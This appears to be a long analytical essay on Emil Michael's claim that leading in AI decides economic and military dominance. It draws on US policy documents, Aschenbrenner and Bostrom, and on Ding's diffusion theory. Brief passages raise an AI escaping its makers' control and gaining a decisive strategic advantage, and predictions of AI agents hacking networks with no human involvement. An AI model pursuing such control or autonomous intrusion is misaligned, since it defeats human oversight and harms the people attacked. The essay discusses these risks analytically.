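# Emil Michael's claim that the winner of the AI race will dominate economically and militarily

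## What Emil Michael said and the terms needed to judge it

The AI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. American officials have for years treated it as a contest over national power, and have used that view to defend limits on chip sales to China, lighter regulation and faster military adoption. Emil Michael, the US Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, put the reasoning briefly on 25 August 2026, saying that technological dominance, above all in AI, will decide which country dominates economically and militarily.

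Much policy depends on whether this is true. If the country that leads in AI will also dominate economically and militarily, almost any sacrifice to stay ahead is worthwhile, and a rule that slows American companies by a few months could be a grave mistake. If AI is one large source of power among several, policymakers can weigh that delay against the rule's benefits, as they would with any other regulation.

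### The interview

Michael was speaking at "AI is Here: What to Fear, What to Embrace", an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart News. Matthew Boyle, the site's Washington bureau chief, asked him what would happen if the United States lost the AI race to China. Breitbart published its account the next day.

Michael answered that in the 20th century military power led to technological dominance, which in turn led to economic dominance. In the 21st century, he said, technology comes first and determines the other two. He then tied economic leadership to the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency, which central banks hold in quantity and in which traders and borrowers price much of the world's trade and debt. By this reasoning, if the United States fell behind in AI, it would put its military superiority, its economic lead and the standing of its currency at risk all at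 once.

The 20th-century half of Michael's claim has some support. Military money funded the development of radar, jet engines, satellite navigation and the network that became the internet, and civilian industries later built on them. But the sequence is too simple as general history. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1914, when its army was small by European standards, and that economy is a large part of why it could outproduce its enemies in two world wars. In that case economic strength led to military strength, which fits neither of Michael's two sequences.

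His claim about the present century could still be right, since it doesn't depend on the older pattern. When defence budgets paid for the leading technology, a government could largely decide who got it and when. Private companies now build the strongest AI and sell it to almost anyone, so a defence department that believes technology decides everything is relying on technology it does not own.

The headline claim that the winner of the AI race will dominate economically and militarily is close to Michael's argument, but not the same. He spoke of technological dominance, which covers more than AI. Applied AI is one of six "critical technology areas" at his own Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The others are biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information technology, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons.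 His argument supports the headline claim only if AI outweighs the other five areas or speeds up progress in all of them. The second idea is a serious one, and probably what most people who share Michael's view have in mind.

The word "winner" also implies a finishing line, though a country can hold technological dominance for fifty years and then lose it, as Britain did. Boyle had asked about an American defeat, which is not quite the same as a Chinese victory, because the United States could lose a great deal by falling behind without China gaining as much. For example, central banks that lost faith in the dollar might spread their reserves over several currencies and gold, leaving no country in the position the United States had held.

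### Michael and his office

Michael came to the Pentagon from the technology industry. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* that he began his career at Goldman Sachs and moved in 1999 to Tellme Networks, a voice-recognition company that Microsoft later bought for roughly $800 million. From 2009 to 2011 he was a White House fellow and worked for Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, on projects in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan. He joined the ride-hailing company Uber as chief business officer in 2013 and helped it raise nearly $15 billion as it expanded aggressively worldwide. (His official biography puts the sum at over $20 billion.) He left in 2017, after an investigation into Uber's workplace that led the company to change many of its policies and leaders.

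Donald Trump chose Michael for his present post in December 2024. Michael took the oath on 20 May 2025, with a brief to favour speed and bring in new suppliers, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). The office has two names because the Trump administration has called the US Department of Defense the "Department of War" since September 2025, though formally changing the name would take an act of Congress.

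The post also makes him the department's chief technology officer. According to his official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, he directs and oversees all the department's research, development and prototyping. That includes the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research and paid for the forerunner of the internet. So Michael has a large say in which technologies the American armed forces invest in. He also sits on President Trump's task force on AI. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use executive powers to restrain AI companies that refuse to work with the government.

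Michael's answer to Boyle matched what he had been saying for months. Lazarus quotes him as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era" when he set out a new technology strategy for the department. In an internal memo that cut the department's priority technologies to six, he wrote that it must become "AI-first". Lazarus also sees in his career, and in his public fight with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, a belief that control of a transformative technology cannot stay in private hands when national security is at stake. This is Lazarus's interpretation, not a statement by Michael, but it fits the theory he gave on stage, because someone who thinks one technology decides both economic and military dominance has an obvious reason to want the state to control it.

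Michael has also had money in the industry. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026) reported that his financial disclosures showed a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor of Anthropic. Gizmodo, following an investigation by the news outlet The Lever, reported that the disclosure he filed when he took office listed vested and unvested stock in Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Decrypt, a technology news site, has since reported that he sold it. The holding is more relevant to the quarrel with Anthropic than to his argument about national power, which many people with no such investments also accept.

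### The event's sponsor

Breitbart held the event with Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group that says it wants to cut "red tape" to enable American AI innovation. The group launched in March 2026, publicly led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and pledged to spend $100 million on the November midterm elections. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the money never appeared. The group set up a political action committee, which is the usual way to raise and spend campaign money in the US, but dissolved it before it had raised or spent anything. Hashim also found no record of gifts to other committees. The group has registered a lobbyist, sponsored the Breitbart event, and posted videos of people sceptical of AI regulation. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, has gathered evidence that a paid influencer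 campaign amplified some of those videos.

A Utah company filing lists three directors of Innovation Council Action, and Hashim's main finding is that two of them are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm David Sacks founded. The two are Mark Woolway, Craft's president, and Brian Murray, its chief operating officer. The third director, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Sacks, who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had endorsed the group at its launch. Craft replied that it neither gives to the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may join the boards of non-profits in a personal capacity. The group and the White House did not answer Hashim's questions.

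So the filing shows an overlap in people, but not who funds or directs the group. It still gives useful context for Michael's remarks. The sponsor opposes most regulation of AI, and "we lose everything if China gets there first" is a powerful argument against it. Michael had good reason to expect a friendly audience, and Boyle had already assumed in the question that there was a race one side could lose.

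### How AI is made, copied and used

Much of the disagreement about Michael's claim depends on a few facts about how AI is made and how it spreads, which are described in specialized terms.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips in data centres, and they need more chips to run it for users. This computing capacity is called compute. Because American companies design the best chips, the US government can try to hold China back with export controls, rules that limit the chips, and the remote access to chips, that companies may sell to Chinese customers. Michael evidently sees a domestic use for such rules too, since export controls were among the tools he promised to use against uncooperative AI companies in the interview with The Information.

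AI models are much easier to copy than chips. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. These are called open-weight models. Even when a developer keeps the parameters secret, a rival can train another model on the original's answers. This method, called distillation, reproduces part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. The first country to develop an AI capability may therefore not be the only one to have it for long.

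A country can also have a model without getting much out of it. Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology when it improves many industries and takes decades to spread through them. Diffusion is this spread into everyday use, across an economy or an armed force. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about a generation. If AI follows the same course, the country that reorganises its firms and army fastest may do better than the country that had the best model first.

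Some people expect superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, to break that pattern. They also think it could arrive quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and progress accelerates. The first country where this happened might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all its rivals combined.

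The Trump administration has made this vocabulary harder to use. In September 2026, a month after Michael spoke, an executive order told all federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the order marked no technical milestone and left existing regulation unchanged. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office under the order but runs the same programmes. In government documents from autumn 2026 onwards, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind, including software that sorts invoices, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems beyond human ability.

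The confusion matters because there may be two races. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, separates the competition with China for economic and military supremacy from the race towards superintelligence. He calls the first a familiar game of great-power politics with new pieces, and sees the second as a contest between humanity and its own creations rather than between nations. "Conflating these races invites catastrophe", he warns. Boyle's question and Michael's answer were both about the competition with China. Yet the boldest version of what Michael said, in which one lead settles everything, is easiest to believe if the technology is superintelligence, so an argument can shift from one race to the other without anybody noticing.

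### Four claims in one

The headline version of Michael's claim is true only if four separate things hold, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim first requires the race to have a winner, which means one country must get clearly ahead on a measure that people agree on in advance. Agreeing on one is hard because the United States might have better models while China has more electricity, more factory robots or more people using AI at work, so people using different measures could correctly name different winners.

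The lead must also last long enough to be used. Let L be the length of the lead, and T the time a country needs to turn better AI into higher output or into weapons in service. Leading brings dominance only if L is greater than T, or if the leader does something early on that its rivals cannot undo. Much of the disagreement over Michael's claim is about L and T. If companies and armies take twenty years to reorganise around a technology, a one-year lead matters little, because the follower will have nearly the same models for nineteen of those years. The same lead could be decisive if AI itself cut T to a few months, or if L kept growing because the leader used its AI to do its research.

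For the claim to hold, a lasting lead must then bring economic dominance. The United States has the larger economy at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjustment for local prices, so the choice of measure matters. Michael's remark about the dollar adds a further step, that the leading economy will also have the leading currency. That step could fail even if the others hold, because central banks choose a currency only partly for the size of the economy behind it. They also consider whether they trust the country's courts and bond market, and whether the currency is already widely used.

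The lead must also bring military dominance, which could mean anything from somewhat better targeting to the power to defeat any opponent with losses the victor would accept. The weaker version is easy to accept, but anyone defending the stronger one has to account for geography, ammunition stocks, and nuclear-armed opponents.

The claim requires all of these conditions to hold. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that one country gets clearly ahead, 60% likely that its lead then lasts, and 60% likely that a lasting lead brings both economic and military dominance. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. These figures are invented to show how someone can think each step more likely than not and still think the conclusion probably false. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would put the last two figures much higher.

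### A weak reading and a strong one

People who argue about this claim often misunderstand each other because it can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that AI matters greatly to national power, and a country that neglects it will be poorer and less safe than it might have been. The strong reading is that one country will gain lasting dominance over the rest because it led in AI.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains both the strong and weak readings within two sentences. It describes a race for "global dominance", which is the strong reading or close to it. Then it predicts, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". That is much closer to the weak reading because, unlike dominance, such benefits can go to several countries at once.

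The weak reading is that more and better AI makes a country stronger, whatever its rivals are doing. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it doesn't require a winner or a lasting lead. People go wrong when they use evidence for the weak reading to support the strong one. If AI helps an army find targets faster or a company write software more cheaply, that is good evidence that AI matters, but it does little to show whether one country can keep those gains from the others. To judge that, it would help to know how quickly followers catch up and whether early leaders in past technologies turned their lead into lasting power.

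Michael's wording leans towards the strong reading, because he said that technological dominance determines economic and military dominance, not that it contributes to them. But his words fit an intermediate reading about as well, in which a country dominates economically and militarily only for as long as it leads in technology. On that reading, no country wins permanently. The United States would have to keep renewing its lead, and a bad decade could undo its earlier gains. That would be a reason for steady investment more than for a sprint, and a few months' delay for safety testing would look much less dangerous than it would if the race had a finishing line.

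## The view that leading in AI decides economic and military power

The idea Michael put to the Breitbart audience is older than today's AI boom. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students in an open lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". People who quote him usually leave out what he added, that he would not want any single country to hold a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. He didn't explain how the leader would come to rule, and Russia never came near leading. The remark mattered mainly in Washington, where people often cited it as evidence that America's rivals saw AI as a contest for power.

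Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this view in June 2024 in a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that by about 2027 AI could do the job of an AI researcher. A company could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in a year or less and develop superintelligence. He compared the military consequences to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps twenty or thirty years destroyed Iraq's large army and lost few of its own soldiers. He argued that if AI could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided. He also warned that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the lead, and he expected the US government to end up running the work itself, much as it ran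 the Manhattan Project.

This is still one of the most complete arguments for the strong reading, and every step assumes that superintelligence will arrive quickly. American officials have since adopted much of its conclusion as policy but have said far less about that assumption.

### How the claim became US policy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the banner "Winning the Race", is mostly a list of instructions and recommendations to federal agencies. They should find and repeal rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI regulation when awarding AI-related money, and speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. Abroad, they should help American firms sell allies the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software and standards) and tighten export controls on advanced chips. The armed forces should adopt AI aggressively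 and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

In this plan, the winner is the country with the largest AI ecosystem, which roughly means the one whose chips and models the most people use and build on. The White House compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won. That comparison gives little support to the strong reading, because the space race had an agreed finish line and the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after American astronauts crossed it in 1969.

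Two passages suggest that the plan doesn't assume a long lead in the models themselves. One names slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to getting value from AI. The other calls for the government to test American frontier models for dangerous capabilities because those are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". If rivals will soon have the same capabilities, then L, the length of the lead, is short, and the winner has to profit from something other than having the model first. In the plan, that is meant to be the ecosystem. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, by January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had reduced the plan to three priorities for Congress: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

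The Department of War (2026) put the military version of this view more bluntly in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth, which set out a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department issued two related memoranda alongside it, and Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later.

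Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Michael's office sets up, can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. New AI contracts must also permit "any lawful use", which Michael was also demanding of Anthropic.

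Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race" and concludes that "speed wins". But he expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", with no point at which somebody has won, and he calls cycle time and adoption rates decisive. The 30-day rule counts from public release, by which time foreign engineers may be using the same model or distilling it. Any advantage would have to come from putting the model to work faster than the enemy does, and the United States would have to regain it with every release. This is the intermediate reading, in which dominance lasts only as long as the lead. Hegseth is still willing to accept considerable risk for that lead. He tells the department to regard moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

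On 18 August 2026, a week before Michael's interview, the White House released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Willrich (2026) notes in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* that it was the first document with that title since 1995. The strategy directs agencies to concentrate research on battlefield advantage, protect that research from theft, speed up procurement, and keep assessing where the United States should compete and where restraint would serve it better.

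The White House strategy lists AI and autonomy as one of three battlefield priorities, alongside undersea warfare and space. The White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. It also acknowledges significant uncertainty about how and when some fast-moving technologies will affect national security. It says artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The strategy presents AI as very important, but not as the one technology that decides economic and military power.

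Outside government, people state the strong reading more freely. In *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, an opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, Waller warns that "falling behind may mean never catching up" and concludes that America cannot tolerate a peer competitor in AI. The concern is not confined to Republicans. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, called leadership in AI crucial for economic and military benefits in a talk described in Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power*. He firmly holds the weak reading, and expects AI to have huge military effects through better intelligence and better decisions.

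### What Michael and Sacks have said elsewhere

Michael made a longer case in *Deterrence by Design* (2025), a panel on AI and China at the Reagan National Defense Forum. He said the United States was ahead because it had the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips, and because the administration was clearing obstacles to energy and data centres. The Chinese had good open models, he said, but had distilled them from American ones. He still worried about China's ability to mobilise from the top down, combine its data, develop its own chips at Huawei and put more people on the research. He concluded that state and local rules must not slow the AI companies, which he called "crown jewels" for both the economy and the military.

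On the same stage he admitted that his department was "vastly" underusing AI compared with the general population. He called spreading AI through the department his number one priority for the rest of his term, which he would not do if he believed that having the best models was enough. He evidently also thinks a country needs factories as well as models. On the technology podcast No Priors, in the episode *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), he discussed China's military build-up and the million people who had used GenAI.mil in its first month, but also hypersonic weapons, drones, critical materials and the need to rebuild American manufacturing.

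Michael used his most dramatic language in March 2026, on the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). He said AI was "as powerful as a nuclear bomb" and like "50,000 geniuses in a data center", so that a small country could coerce the world. He was partly relaying what the heads of AI companies say about their own products, and his point was that the military can't depend on a supplier with that much power. Later in the episode he predicted that OpenAI's coding tool, which had been behind Anthropic's, would nearly catch up within twelve months. If a lead between two American companies closes that fast, a lead between two countries may not be permanent either. But it could last longer, because Chinese companies have fewer good chips and because American rivals can hire each other's researchers, as Michael himself described on the podcast.

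David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan as the president's AI adviser, has a different idea of victory, which he repeatedly defined in 2025 by market share. He said the United States will have won if most of the world runs on American chips and models in a few years, and lost if it runs on Huawei's chips and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August of that year he also argued that predictions of a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, had turned out wrong because the leading models were converging in performance. One of the chief architects of the race policy therefore rejected the mechanism on which Aschenbrenner's case depends. Sacks's version doesn't need that mechanism, but without it the prize is commercial and diplomatic more than military.

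### Four ways a lead could become dominance

People who hold this view draw on four mechanisms, often together, but each depends on different assumptions.

Aschenbrenner's mechanism is the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. Followers normally catch up because copying is easier than inventing, but here the gap can widen instead. For that to happen, AI has to do almost all of the research, including choosing which ideas to try, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Testing ideas also takes compute, and better models can't quickly produce more chips. The leader must also keep its results secret, since a follower who steals or distils the model gets much of the benefit without doing the research. If all this holds, the lead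 reinforces itself and the strong reading becomes plausible. This mechanism supports that reading more than any other on the list.

Revenue can also reinforce a lead, because the company with the best model earns the most, buys more compute and trains a better model. At the Reagan National Defense Forum the investor Joe Lonsdale described the same loop in reverse: if regulation stopped companies from turning AI into profitable services, nobody could keep paying for the infrastructure. The loop works only while customers will pay well for the best model instead of taking a cheaper one that is nearly as good. On the same panel Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defence contractor Booz Allen, said some Silicon Valley companies were already building on Qwen, the open model family of China's Alibaba, because it cost less. The leader also needs suppliers with enough chips and electricity to sell. And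 a government that cares enough can replace missing revenue with subsidies, as China's has done in other industries. This mechanism alone therefore supports only the weak reading. It can make the leader richer and keep it ahead for some years, as it does in aircraft and chipmaking, but neither industry has given one country dominance over the rest.

Sacks and the White House put most weight on other countries building on the leader's technology. A government that runs its hospitals and tax office on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch. It may then follow American standards and hesitate to oppose Washington, which could threaten to cut off supplies. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Beall (2025) urged the United States to deploy its technology worldwide "before friends and allies are forced to choose Beijing's alternative". This kind of influence depends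 on high switching costs and a supplier that can withhold something. Chips meet these conditions fairly well, but an open-weight model doesn't, because its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it. This creates a tension for the White House, which praised open models for their geostrategic value in 2025. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the White House named 15 critical technology areas a year later without mentioning open models.

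Using this kind of dependence as leverage also weakens it. Britain let operators rely heavily on Huawei equipment in their mobile networks, then in 2020 ordered them to remove it from their 5G networks by 2027. The removal was slow and costly, but it was possible once Britain decided the supplier was a danger. If the United States often threatened to switch off its customers' AI, it would give them the same reason to leave. This mechanism therefore also supports only the weak reading. It could bring the leader influence, a large share of the profits and perhaps some help with keeping business in dollars, but it would not obviously lead to military dominance over a China that buys none of the American package.

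The last mechanism is early discovery of a weapon or of a way into other people's computers. Cyber attack is the most concrete case. At the Reagan National Defense Forum, Rozanski said he expected AI agents to attack networks with essentially no human involvement during 2026, and Lonsdale said friends of his could already break into almost anything with the latest tools. The first country with such a system could fix flaws in its own software before anyone else knew about them, while keeping a way into its rivals' systems. This works only if rivals are slow to find and fix the same flaws, and if the leader keeps the capability secret or acts before it spreads. Physical weapons would also need factories and tests, which take time however quickly AI produces the design.

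Whether early discovery supports the strong reading depends on how the leader uses its head start. If it used those months to gather intelligence, it would be better informed, but its rival would eventually catch up. If it could disable the rival's data centres or nuclear forces, the rival might never catch up. Few people would doubt that a leader could gather intelligence, but disabling those targets would require a government willing to attack a nuclear power relying on a capability it had never used at scale.

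These mechanisms also conflict with each other. A company has to sell access to its best models to win revenue and foreign customers, and every sale gives rivals more answers to train on, but a country that wants a runaway lead in research or a secret weapon has to hold its best models back. American policy is trying to do both, which may be sensible while nobody knows which mechanism matters most. Still, a defender of the strong reading can't count the full benefit of each.

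### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the theory behind the strong reading in *Superintelligence* (2014), long before the theory had much to do with China. He asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". His answer depended on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

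Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the AI does much of the work, each improvement in its ability adds to the effort going into the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as quickly, which it would if the easy improvements ran out or experiments needed more and more compute.

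He illustrates why timing matters with an example along these lines. One project is six months ahead of the next. It takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of its own improving, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore has superintelligence after twelve months. The follower's AI doesn't do most of its own improving until month fifteen and doesn't reach superintelligence until month eighteen, so the leader is the only one with superintelligence for six months.

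A simpler calculation shows that how much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's AI is 2^(L/D) times as capable. With a six-month lead and a doubling every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable, an advantage a rival might offset with better training or more soldiers. With a doubling every two months, it is 8 times as capable, and with a doubling every month, 64 times. This is the best argument that a lead of a few months can matter, and it is why evidence about the speed of progress is so important to Michael's claim.

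That calculation is only about AI, though. Someone still has to turn the AI into power, and the time that takes, T, must also shrink. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could do this by hacking, persuading people or inventing new weapons. Critics think this step is harder than he suggests, since much of the world consists of mines, factories and ministries that don't speed up just because a computer produces a good idea. Even a country that held the advantage might choose not to use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

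Bostrom's theory also complicates the case for trying to win a race. In his book, the AI itself may hold the decisive strategic advantage if its makers fail to control it. Beall accepts the competition with China but told Congress that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". The conditions that would make a short lead decisive would also give the leader the least time to check the AI it has built.

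### Assuming the race, and preparing for the worse case

None of the three official documents really argues that there is a race of the kind they describe. Singh (2026), who writes a newsletter on security and law, makes this objection to Hegseth's memorandum in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*. Singh notes that the memorandum uses the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture and treats the race as a settled fact. In Singh's view, once officials accept that, every safeguard looks like an obstacle and speed becomes mandatory. Singh adds that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from firms that profit from the alarm.

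This is a fair description of the memorandum but a weaker objection to the policy. A directive to generals isn't where one would expect a theory of power, and the view has a good reply. A government only needs to think it possible that AI will decide everything, because one of the two mistakes it could make is worse than the other. If it races and AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, it has wasted money and tolerated some avoidable accidents, but if it holds back and the lead turns out to be decisive, it may have no chance to correct the error. The émigré scientists who urged the United States in 1939 to look into an atomic bomb feared a German one that never came close to existing, but given what they knew, they were right to take the possibility seriously.

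The August strategy comes closest to saying this. In it, the White House argues that leading in technologies whose consequences are still unclear reduces "the risk that a breakthrough catches the United States by surprise". By this argument, Singh's point about measurement is a reason to prepare, because planners have to allow for more bad news when a rival's progress is harder to judge.

How much preparation a possible decisive lead justifies depends partly on how far a policy shifts the odds of winning, which officials rarely try to estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lead in AI is decisive, and that a country coming second would then lose 100 units of whatever it values. If a policy of haste cuts the chance of coming second from 50% to 30%, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 2 units. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks a decisive lead likely, or defeat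 far worse, will get a much bigger answer. This kind of calculation easily justifies spending on intelligence about foreign AI projects or on guarding American models against theft, but it might not justify waiving a weapons test to save three weeks.

The same haste could also raise the chance of losing control of a powerful AI. If it raised that chance by one percentage point, and losing control also did 100 units of harm, the added risk would cancel half the benefit. Beall applies worst-case reasoning to this danger in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, where he argues that "only a fool" would dismiss with certainty the warnings of the people building these systems. Hegseth weighs the two risks against each other in one sentence of his memorandum, but he doesn't estimate either.

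## The view that using AI widely matters more than building it first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, whether or not they had led in inventing them. He thinks this history is evidence against the case for racing, which assumes that power goes to the country that builds the best AI first.

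In Ding's theory, as in the account Michael gave on stage, technology decides which economy leads, and economic leadership underlies power. Ding disagrees with Michael about what it means to lead in a technology.

### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, long the usual explanation of how technology makes great powers rise and fall. According to the theory, each era has a few fast-growing industries built on recent breakthroughs, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1880s, and the country that makes the breakthroughs nearly monopolizes those industries, earns exceptional profits and overtakes its rivals. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he had studied the industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and that the evidence from every case went against this theory.

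In leading-sector theory, the gains from a technology come early, while the new industry is growing fastest, and mostly within that industry. Ding thinks the large gains come decades later, once many industries have reorganised around the technology, and go to the country that has done this most thoroughly.

He explains differences between countries mainly by what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A few brilliant scientists can make a breakthrough, but thousands of firms need ordinary engineers to install the technology and adapt it. In industrial Britain, mechanics' institutes provided some of this training through evening lectures. For computers, universities provided it through computer science degrees.

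A government that believes in leading sectors will guard its secrets, fund advanced research and train an elite. Ding would put more effort into increasing the number of people who can use the technology, and he thinks American officials harm their own country when they turn away Chinese students who would be among them.

### Three industrial revolutions

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. Their exchange is a good guide to how much his cases can support.

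Britain pulled ahead of its rivals in the first industrial revolution. Leading-sector theorists credit cotton and steam, while Ding credits the spread of machinery across many trades, helped by associations that supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. This case gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other, because Britain also invented much of the machinery, so both theories predict its lead.

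The second case is more useful because the leading inventor and the eventual winner were different countries. In the late 19th century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the most advanced parts of the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another. He notes that they applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did. The United States also had more people and natural resources than Germany, so diffusion was not its only advantage.

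Ding's third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. By the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and several other advanced industries, and leading-sector theory implied that Japan would pull ahead. But American firms adopted computers more widely than Japanese firms did, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, thinks there is a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match America's total output. It also put off economic reform, and grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. His reply answers the charge that Japan never came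 close, but it doesn't show that slow diffusion stopped it, because Japan also had a property crash and an ageing population.

Ding also compares many countries statistically to test whether those that train more software engineers use computers more widely. This comparison supports his claim that skills lead to diffusion. His claim that diffusion leads to power still depends on a handful of historical cases, which are weak evidence for a general law, though leading-sector theory has no more cases to draw on.

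Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, finds the book persuasive about the past but doubts that it helps anyone plan, because officials can't be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and if the gains take decades, few politicians will pay for them. Ding answers that researchers can get some warning from patents by counting how many fields have begun to use a technology's vocabulary. The difficulty of identifying a general-purpose technology matters less for AI, since hardly anyone in this debate doubts that AI has uses in most industries.

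### The military counterpart

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, has a related theory about armed forces, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an armed force has to reorganise itself. Reorganising may mean changing what the force thinks its main job is and which officers get promoted.

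The history of aircraft carriers shows how using a technology well can matter more than inventing it. Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. Because that navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, it saw the carrier as a support ship whose aircraft would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies had the better idea of using it as a moving airfield that could attack on its own. At Midway in 1942, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in a battle that neither side's battleships joined.

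Carrier warfare is very expensive and requires a navy to reorganise itself around its pilots, so most navies gave up on copying it and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead. The United States has kept a large advantage in carriers ever since. Horowitz's theory therefore allows for lasting leads, but they come from adopting something that others can't afford or can't reorganise themselves to use.

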